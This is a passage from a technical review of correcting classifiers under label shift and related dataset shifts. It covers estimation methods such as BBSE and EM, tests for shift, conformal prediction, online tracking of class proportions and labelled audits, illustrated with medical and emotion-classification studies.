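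The benefit of a fitted intercept varies widely between pairs of datasets. It cut the excess from 0.172 to 0.008 when moving from BRIGHTER to GoEmotions, but only from 0.191 to 0.081 when moving from XED to BRIGHTER. Öhman and Koufakou also compared the datasets using a single model with a separate output for each. On the same 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output flagged 71% as fearful and the GoEmotions output 8%, but the two ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a fitted intercept can correct this kind of disagreement.

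For surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER outputs had a rank correlation of only 0.33 on BRIGHTER texts. Among the texts that the BRIGHTER output ranked high and the XED output ranked low, BRIGHTER's annotators had marked 64% as surprised, compared with 1 of the 28 texts in the opposite group. The word "surprise" means different things in the two datasets, which is concept shift. Across the 30 transfers, the models lost 55% of their ability to separate texts that express an emotion from texts that don't, and no adjustment that keeps the order of the texts can recover it.

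### Corrections that had to estimate the proportions

In the blood-cell study described earlier, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, BBSE lowered macro-F1 in every scenario, by up to 0.051. The researchers kept 15 pretrained image networks frozen and trained a simple classifier on the output of each to recognise five kinds of white blood cell, using images from one collection. The 18 scenarios came from three other collections, made with different equipment, each tested in six mixtures of cell types ranging from equal shares to 80% neutrophils.

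Label shift clearly fails here. Among cells of the same type, the researchers could tell which collection a cell came from with 99% accuracy using only the networks' output, so the images within each class had changed. This change also made the estimated class proportions wrong. Macro-F1 on the source was at least 0.98, so the confusion matrix is nearly diagonal and BBSE hardly adjusts the predicted frequencies. But on one new collection, one network's classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes and 45% of eosinophils as neutrophils. If each type makes up 20% of cells and the classifier still recognises neutrophils, those errors raise the neutrophils' apparent share to about 40%. The correction then makes the classifier favour neutrophils even more.

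The metric also contributes to the poor result, because a correction that favours the most common class tends to lower the F1 of rare classes. The researchers attribute the failure to both this effect and the unreliable estimate. They did not report a run with the true proportions, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The breast-cancer study by Liu and colleagues shows the effect of the metric more clearly. Their classifier distinguished six tumour subtypes, but the two target cohorts used a standard without the claudin-low subtype. The table compares EM with and without the information that this subtype was absent, in a cohort of 987 patients and one of 266.

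| | Accuracy, larger cohort | Macro-F1, larger cohort | Accuracy, smaller cohort | Macro-F1, smaller cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six classes, uncorrected | 73.8% | 0.585 | 63.2% | 0.504 |
| Six classes, EM | 76.0% | 0.586 | 68.4% | 0.541 |
| Five classes, uncorrected | 79.7% | 0.757 | 68.4% | 0.626 |
| Five classes, EM | 80.7% | 0.737 | 74.1% | 0.683 |

In the larger cohort, adding EM to the five-class version raised accuracy and improved the Brier score from 0.291 to 0.275, but macro-F1 fell from 0.757 to 0.737. The correction worked as designed, but a hospital that cares most about rare subtypes could reasonably leave it out. In the smaller cohort, where the mixture of subtypes differed more from the training data, EM improved all three measures.

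Without the information about claudin-low, EM estimated the subtype's share of the larger cohort at close to 7.6%, the share of patients the classifier had assigned to it. The assumption fails because the cohort's standard classifies such tumours as other subtypes, mainly basal-like, so "basal-like" covers a wider range of tumours in the target than in the source.

Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods they tried, and their simulations show when a missing class can be detected. They generated 720 artificial cohorts, some with one or more classes missing, and used EM to guess which classes were missing. The guesses had an average F1 of 0.995 when nothing else had changed, but only 0.54 when the inputs had also shifted strongly and the proportions of the other classes had changed. An alternative method, which compared statistical models with and without each class, reported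 a missing class in 27 of 30 cohorts where none was missing.

A class merged into a similar one can do more damage than an absent class. When Liu and colleagues recorded all the Luminal B tumours in a simulated cohort as Luminal A, accuracy was still 79.4%, which looks good, but reconciling the two lists of classes would have raised it by 12 points.

### Factorizable joint shift

These failures have led researchers to look for assumptions that allow the inputs within a class to change in some limited way. One of these, factorizable joint shift, requires the importance weight to be a product of a function of the input and a function of the class:

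q(x,y)/p(x,y) = h(x) g(y)

A factorizable shift is a label shift when h is constant and a covariate shift when g is constant. Tasche shows that every factorizable shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. Such a shift could occur in a town where an outbreak coincides with the arrival of many young workers.

The target posterior is then proportional to g(y) p(y|x), because h(x) is the same for every class and cancels. With two classes, the correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, g(pos)/g(neg). This is the fitted intercept from the emotion study. The new analyser also causes a factorizable shift. The right repair multiplies every patient's odds by e⁻¹, or 0.37, although the prevalence has not changed, so the class proportions don't determine the factor as they would under label shift.

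Unlabelled inputs don't determine it either. In the coughing town, where 10% of people were ill in the source and half the target coughs, all of these are factorizable shifts:

| Factor on the odds | Ill share of the target | Probability of illness, coughers | Probability of illness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 17% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 2.6 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 9 (label shift) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

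For every share of ill people between 0 and 100%, some factor fits the unlabelled data. The assumption allows more kinds of shift than label shift or covariate shift, but it leaves developers unable to estimate that share from the unlabelled data, which is what they most want to do.

It becomes useful when the class proportions are known from elsewhere. The factor is then the only unknown, and the developers can choose the value that makes the corrected probabilities, averaged over the target inputs, equal the known share. In the analyser example, a survey showing that 10% of patients are positive would give a factor of 0.37 and repair the classifier completely. With the same survey, the ordinary posterior correction would make no change. Tasche reports a proof that, with two classes, the solution exists and is unique. For more general labels, he gives a procedure that matches the inputs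 and the class proportions in turn, but no proof that it converges.

Tasche also explains why a good fit to the unlabelled data is weak support for EM. If the proportions that EM finds don't reproduce the target inputs exactly, an additional covariate shift can often account for the mismatch without changing the corrected probabilities. When the label is continuous, even assuming label shift may not determine a unique label distribution. In one of Tasche's examples, the share of a two-category input in its first category rises from 16% to 40%. EM reproduced the 40% almost perfectly from three different starting points, but found a different label distribution each time. Assuming covariate shift gave a fourth distribution.

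### Generalised label shift and open-set label shift

Generalised label shift assumes that label shift holds for some representation of the input, z = G(x), even though it fails for the input itself. For example, if two hospitals print different logos on their X-rays, the images of pneumonia differ between them, but a representation that ignores the logo may have the same distribution for pneumonia cases at both. Given such a representation, BBSE and EM can estimate the class proportions from z. Tasche shows that if z also keeps all the information x has about the class in both populations, the shift in the original inputs is factorizable.

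Finding a suitable representation without target labels is the hard part. In *Generalized Label Shift Correction via Minimum Uncertainty Principle*, Luo and Ren (2022) use "generalized label shift" for any change in both the class proportions and the inputs within classes. They object that earlier methods assume training will produce such a representation. Their method tries to match the source and target populations class by class while keeping the classes far apart.

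A common method is to learn a representation that has the same overall distribution in the source and the target. This does harm if the class proportions have changed. Suppose 10% of the source and 50% of the target are positive. A classifier that uses this representation and is perfect on the source flags 10% of the source, so it also flags 10% of the target and misses positives that make up at least 40% of the target. Luo and Ren prove a related result for two classes. One term in a standard bound on the target error is at least as large as the difference in class proportions when the overall distributions match, but smaller than that difference when the distributions within each class match. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

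Under open-set label shift, the target can contain a class that the source lacks. The features of each known class have the same distribution as in the source, but those of the new class can have any distribution. The first section's town with unrecorded hay fever is an example. Since 80% of ill people cough and only 50% of the town does, at most 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the town can be ill. The same calculation with people who don't cough gives a limit of 62.5% for the well. The unlabelled data give no lower limit for either group, since the new class could account for everyone.

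Developers can learn more about the class proportions if some inputs never occur in the new class. Suppose a blood marker shows up in 30% of ill people and in nobody else, including people with hay fever. If 3% of the town has the marker, 10% of the town is ill. Ill people then account for 2 percentage points of the 50% who don't cough, so at most 0.48/0.8 = 60% of the town is well, and at least 30% must belong to the new class. This depends on nobody in the new class having the marker, which developers can't test without examples of the class. Liu and colleagues similarly object that work on open-set shift assumes the target's classes can be identified from the data.

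### Small departures from label shift

Label shift rarely holds exactly, so it matters how quickly the guarantees weaken when it is violated. For losses between 0 and 1, a violation adds 2(1 + λ)d to the error bound that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved for RLLS, where d is the average over target cases of |1 − p(x|y)/q(x|y)| and is zero under exact label shift. This extra term does not shrink with more data.

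For an analyser that reads 0.05 too high, d is 0.04, so the bound grows by 0.16 with full weights and by 0.08 without them. The real effect is much smaller, since BBSE would estimate 10.9% positives instead of 10%. For the analyser that reads 0.5 too high, d is 0.39 and the bound grows by 1.6 with full weights. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The result is useful mainly as a reason to shrink the weights if the inputs may have changed. Developers can't calculate d, because it depends on how the target's inputs are distributed within each class.

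Sometimes a recorded attribute explains why p(x|y) changed. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that symptoms may depend on a patient's city and living conditions as well as on the disease. If the developers know such an attribute, z, they can assume that p(x|y,z) stays the same and compute weights for combinations of class and attribute. In the pollen season example, this would mean recording hay fever separately from health instead of putting both under "not flu".

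### Aligning the inputs and correcting the proportions

Many methods adapt a network to changed inputs without labels. Some align the features of the two populations, and others train the network on its own predictions for target inputs. Most were designed for a target with the same class proportions as the source. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 such methods in *RLSbench*, a benchmark with 14 datasets and over 500 pairs of source and target populations in which both the class proportions and the inputs within each class may change. Many of the methods failed when the proportions changed.

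They then added two steps to each method. During training, they resampled the data to make all classes equally common, using the true labels in the source and the network's predicted labels in the target. After training, they estimated the target's class proportions and reweighted the classifier's predictions accordingly. These steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

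The analyser example shows why the balancing matters. The simplest alignment method shifts the target inputs until their average equals the source average. If the analyser reads 0.5 too high and the prevalence is unchanged, this subtracts exactly 0.5. But suppose the analyser is accurate and an outbreak raises the share of positives from 10% to 50%. The average of x then rises from −0.8 to 0, so the method subtracts 0.8 from every result, and recall drops from 0.46 to 0.18. Alignment has corrected for a change in the analyser when the prevalence changed, which is the opposite of the error BBSE makes when the analyser is replaced.

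The blood-cell study found the same problem. Adjusting the mean and spread of each feature to match the source helped when the cell types were roughly balanced, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when neutrophils dominated, as they do in real blood. A method that trains on the unlabelled target data and rewards varied predictions made results worse in 10 of the 18 scenarios. The researchers' alternative computes an average for each predicted cell type and then averages these, so that common and rare types count equally. It raised macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.059 on average, although it made results worse in 29 of the 270 combinations of network and scenario. With the true cell types, the gain would have been 0.098.

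Applying BBSE after this alignment gave a gain of 0.055, slightly less than the gain from alignment alone. This doesn't contradict *RLSbench*, which measured accuracy rather than macro-F1.

Alignment did little for the mass-shooting classifiers. Sharma and Sharma tried importance weights for covariate shift and a method that matches the correlations between features. Neither found a single top-class incident in the Gun Violence Archive, and both greatly reduced recall on the other databases. A third method, which trains a network so that its internal features don't reveal which database an incident came from, reached a recall of 0.28 on the archive. Its precision was 0.0019, or about 500 false alarms for each true case, because it flagged most of the archive in the runs with high recall. Alignment cannot supply the age, place and history that the archive never recorded.

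## Testing a correction and keeping it current without target labels

Researchers documented these failures using labels from the target population, which developers deciding whether to correct a classifier usually don't have. Developers can still run several checks on the unlabelled inputs, and a few dozen target labels make those checks much stronger.

### Testing whether the class proportions have changed

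Correcting a classifier when the class proportions have not changed only adds noise, so Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first. Their method, black-box shift detection, runs the classifier on held-out source examples and target inputs, then compares the two sets of outputs. The null hypothesis is that the target and source class proportions are equal, q(y) = p(y). Any standard two-sample test works, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Comparing outputs works better than comparing inputs because two-sample tests become much weaker as the number of features grows.

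Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They made training, validation and test sets of 20,000 digits each and deleted varying fractions of the 5s from the training and validation sets. When they deleted none, the test raised false alarms at the rate they had chosen. When they deleted half, it detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the images. It was nearly as good as a test that used the true labels, and it improved as they trained the classifier for longer.

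Detecting a small shift still takes a lot of data. If the share of positives in the running example rises from 10% to 12%, the flagged share rises from 6.2% to 7.1%. Detecting that increase four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, requires about 6,000 target patients.

Saerens and colleagues test the same null hypothesis with the likelihood that EM maximises. They divide the likelihood of the target inputs at EM's estimated class proportions by the likelihood at the source proportions. If the proportions have not changed, twice the logarithm of this ratio follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k classes. The results of the six patients in the EM example are 4.5 times as probable with 50% positives as with 10%, which gives 2 log 4.5 = 3.0. With two classes, significance at the 5% level requires 3.84, so six patients are too few to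 show a change. Twelve patients, with each result occurring twice, would give 6.0, which is significant.

On the Ringnorm data, Saerens and colleagues ran the test ten times at each of nine class proportions, at the 1% level. It was significant in all ten runs at every shifted proportion and in none at the unshifted 50%. The smallest shift was 10 percentage points and each test set had 1,000 cases, so the experiment does not show how the test handles smaller shifts. Like EM, the test also depends on the classifier's scores. If their average on the source differs from the share of positives there, a large enough target sample will produce a significant result even when the populations are identical. Black-box shift detection avoids this because it compares the classifier's scores on the source with its scores on the target.

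Both tests assume label shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that if p(x|y) is fixed, any change in the input distribution must come from the class proportions. Without that assumption, a significant result shows only that the populations differ. The analyser that reads 0.5 too high would produce a significant result in both tests, given a large enough sample, although the prevalence has not changed.

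### Testing label shift itself

With k classes, there are k − 1 unknown class proportions, since the proportions must add up to one. The frequencies of the predicted classes provide k − 1 independent equations, so label shift can fit almost any target data. In the running example, every flagged share between 1.8% and 46.1% corresponds to some share of positives. Dividing the scores into finer bins adds equations without adding unknowns, so label shift can then fail to fit the data.

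In the version of the coughing town with severe and mild coughs, 40% of ill people have a severe cough, 40% have a mild cough and 20% have no cough. Among well people, the figures are 2%, 18% and 80%. Suppose only 10% of the town is still ill, but wood smoke has given many well people a mild cough, so half the town coughs.

| Per 100 people | Severe cough | Mild cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|---|
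| Observed, with wood smoke | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Expected if half the town is ill | 21 | 29 | 50 |
| Best fit under label shift (36% ill) | 16 | 26 | 58 |

If a clinic records only whether people cough, label shift fits the data perfectly with half the town ill. When the clinic records three levels of cough, no share of ill people fits. The chi-square statistic for the best fit is about 20, above the 3.84 needed to reject label shift.

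*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) describes a version of the test for continuous scores. Under label shift, the target's score distribution must be a mixture of the score distributions of source positives and source negatives. The test finds the mixture closest to the target's distribution and uses simulation to check whether the remaining gap exceeds sampling noise. For the analyser that reads 0.5 too high, the closest mixture has about 35% positives and still differs from the target's cumulative distribution by 6 percentage points. The test would usually detect that gap with 1,000 patients but not with 100.

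The test can't detect a change that leaves the target looking like a mixture of the source classes. Vaz and colleagues give the example of a target in which negatives score exactly as positives do. The data then look like a population of only positives, whatever the true share of positives. In the coughing town, if the smoke gave 44% of well people exactly the same symptoms as the ill, the inputs would match those of an outbreak with half the town ill. More inputs or finer bins would not reveal the difference. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) says that neither label shift nor covariate shift can be verified without target labels.

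Lipton and colleagues describe a broader check that weights the source examples by the estimated w(y) and uses a kernel to compare their inputs, or features computed from the inputs, with those of the target examples. This can reveal changes that the scores miss, although some of them, such as a new logo on the X-rays, may not affect the classifier.

### Forecasting the corrected classifier's performance

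Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate at any threshold are the same in the source and target populations. Developers can therefore measure them on held-out source examples at the corrected threshold, then combine them with the estimated class proportions to estimate target precision and accuracy.

Analysts can use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. They resample the labelled examples and the target inputs with replacement, repeat the calculation about a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They must re-estimate the class proportions each time, or the range will be too narrow.

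In the running example, with 1,000 labelled source cases and 1,000 target inputs, BBSE estimates that 50% of target cases are positive, give or take 6.4 percentage points. The table gives the forecasts with approximate 95% ranges, which I calculated from standard-error formulas rather than by resampling.

| Forecast for the target | Uncorrected (threshold 0.5) | Corrected (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
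| Recall | 0.46 (0.36–0.56) | 0.84 (0.77–0.91) |
| Precision | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) | 0.84 (0.76–0.90) |
| Accuracy | 0.72 (0.61–0.83) | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) |

Developers should forecast every metric they care about, because a correction that raises accuracy can lower average recall. Under label shift, average recall depends only on source error rates, so a forecast can show this trade-off before anyone uses the new threshold.

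The bootstrap accounts for sampling noise but not for a wrong assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that every method of estimating target accuracy depends on such an assumption and may be useless under a different kind of shift. In the town where the cough rate has risen to 50%, for example, a classifier that flags everyone who coughs has a forecast accuracy of 0.80 if we assume label shift and 0.64 if we assume covariate shift. Its forecast precision is 0.80 under label shift and 0.31 under covariate shift.

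The standard tool for covariate shift is importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2007. It multiplies each held-out loss by q(x)/p(x), so if the weights are right, the average estimates the loss on the target population.

In the straight-line example, the flat line had a squared error of 2 on the source and 7 on the target, and the sloping line had 7 on the source and 2 on the target. Ordinary cross-validation would choose the flat line, and the weighted version would choose the sloping line given enough data. But even with 1,000 labelled examples and exact weights, the standard errors of the weighted estimates are 3.8 for the flat line and 1.2 for the sloping one, because a few examples far to the right carry most of the weight and also have large losses.

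### Calibrated probabilities and prediction sets

A classifier calibrated on the source is no longer calibrated after label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) restores calibration by weighting the source examples. One method sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the weighted share of positives in its bin. In the running example, 74% of flagged source cases are positive. Weighting positives by 5 and negatives by 0.56 raises this share to 96%, the precision on the target, and raises the share among unflagged cases from 6% to 35%.

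The same correction applies to prediction sets. The usual method, conformal prediction, scores each held-out source example by how far down the classifier's ranking of classes a set must go to include the true class, then picks a cut-off that covers 90% of these examples. Suppose the resulting sets contain the true class for 94% of negatives and 54% of positives. With 10% positives the coverage is 90%, but with 50% positives it falls to 74%. The corrected method picks the cut-off that covers 90% of the examples' total weight.

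If label shift holds and the weights are exactly right, the sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time for any classifier and any sample size. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this only in the limit, as the data used to estimate them grow, and under a technical condition on the scores. In their test on wine quality, sets with the true weights came close to the intended coverage, while sets with BBSE's weights fell slightly short.

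The guarantee holds on average over all target cases, so coverage can still be poor for a rare class. Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider a separate cut-off for each class. Label shift does not change the distribution of scores within a class, so this version needs no weights, but it needs enough source examples of every class.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, tested prediction intervals for a numerical label on simulated data. Weighting kept the coverage of 90% intervals at 90%, while unweighted coverage fell to 83.9% at the strongest shift. Also adjusting the predictions changed only the width of the intervals. When the model had 50 parameters and only 50 training examples, one such adjustment made them up to 43% narrower. Choi generated the data to satisfy label shift and gave the method the exact size of the shift, so the experiments provide little evidence about estimated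 weights.

### Proportions that keep moving

An estimate of the class proportions goes out of date if the proportions keep changing. Lipton and colleagues point out that when the estimate comes from a window of recent inputs, a longer window makes it less noisy but includes older data.

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day, and the prevalence is about 30% and rising by one percentage point a day. The clinic uses BBSE with the running example's classifier and known error rates. From one day's patients, the estimate has a standard error of 8 points. A five-day window reduces this to 3.6 points but lags by 2 points on average, and a 20-day window reduces it to 1.8 points but lags by 9.5. The total error is lowest, at about 4 points, with a window of five or six days. The best length in days is roughly the cube root of

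2v / (mδ²)

where m is the number of patients per day, δ is the daily change in prevalence, and v is the variance of an estimate from a single patient, here 0.65. If the prevalence rose by only 0.1 points a day, the best window would be about 24 days.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) treats the problem as a sequence of rounds. In each round a few unlabelled inputs arrive, and the class proportions may change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Performance is usually measured by dynamic regret, the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best classifier for each round. If prevalence is 30% and the clinic's estimate is 4 points too low, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, a regret of about one extra mistake per 1,000 patients. No algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero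 if the proportions can change arbitrarily in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much the proportions change in total.

A clinic rarely knows the amount of drift in advance. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as online regression, in which an algorithm tracks a moving quantity from noisy measurements. The method achieves the best possible rate of dynamic regret without knowing the amount of drift, and in experiments it often raised accuracy by 1 to 3%.

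*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* updates EM's estimate after every input instead of going back over the whole sample. It adds the new input's corrected scores to the old estimate, and a constant c sets the weight of the old estimate. A smaller c makes each step larger, so the estimate adapts faster but is less accurate.

The paper tested the method on CIFAR-100, with moderately uneven classes in training and very uneven ones in the target. The online version's estimate was closer to the true proportions than ordinary maximum likelihood's (a divergence of 0.082 against 0.109), but not as close as the batch version's (0.053). Classification accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.5% for all three. The target proportions stayed fixed, so these comparisons show how well the method converges but not how well it tracks changing proportions.

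Labels sometimes arrive late, for example when a bank learns weeks afterwards that a payment was fraudulent. Prati and Ribeiro de Faria recommend using them to monitor recall and specificity, which label shift does not change in two-class problems. Their detector raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors based on the error rate. Until a case's label arrives, they use the classifier's calibrated probabilities in its place, so calibration errors bias the interim figures. On real data, this method recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

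### What a labelled audit sample adds

Labels that become available during normal operation often cover a biased selection of cases. A bank, for instance, learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted. An audit avoids this bias by labelling a random sample of the target population.

Even a small audit improves the estimated class proportions. Vaz and colleagues average the audit's estimate with the estimate from unlabelled data, weighting each in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. In the running example, the standard error is 6.4 points for BBSE, 7.1 for an audit of 50 patients, and 4.8 for the combined estimate.

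Developers should compare the BBSE and audit estimates before averaging them. For the analyser that reads 0.5 too high, BBSE estimates 22% positives, while an audit of 100 patients would find about 10%. With 1,000 labelled source cases and 1,000 target inputs, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors. This is strong evidence against label shift, so averaging would mix the audit's correct estimate with BBSE's wrong one.

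An audit can also test the covariate shift assumption. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares prediction errors on the audit sample with source errors weighted by q(x)/p(x). A significant difference means that the assumption or the weights are wrong. A non-significant difference does not confirm that both are right, because p(y|x) can change without changing the distribution of errors.

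Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, tests a correction one label at a time. The developers fix the weights in advance. For each newly labelled case, they divide the corrected classifier's probability for the true class by the uncorrected classifier's, and keep a running product of these ratios. If the uncorrected probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The developers can therefore check it after every label and stop as soon as it passes 20. In the running example, this should take about 11 labelled patients. In the analyser example, the product would tend to shrink, because BBSE's correction makes the probabilities worse.

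Passing the threshold of 20 shows that the correction predicts better than no correction, but its weights may still be inexact. The 5% limit on false alarms also depends on the uncorrected classifier being calibrated. In Choi's simulations with a regression model, the false-alarm rate was 3.25% when the model's stated variance was right and 36% when the true variance was twice that.

Audits need far more labels to measure recall on a rare class. If 1% of the target population is positive, a random audit of 1,000 patients will contain about 10 positives, and if the classifier flags 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 44% to 97%. Estimating a recall of 84% to within 5 percentage points takes about 207 positives, or roughly 20,700 labelled patients.

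Labelling only flagged patients takes less work, but it measures precision and doesn't show how many positives the classifier missed. Splitting the audit between flagged and unflagged patients barely helps, because with the cut-off at 0 only about 1 in 500 unflagged patients is positive, and the developers would still have to label thousands of them to estimate the number missed. Under label shift they could instead use the recall measured on source positives, and a small audit could at least check whether the class proportions and precision match the forecast.
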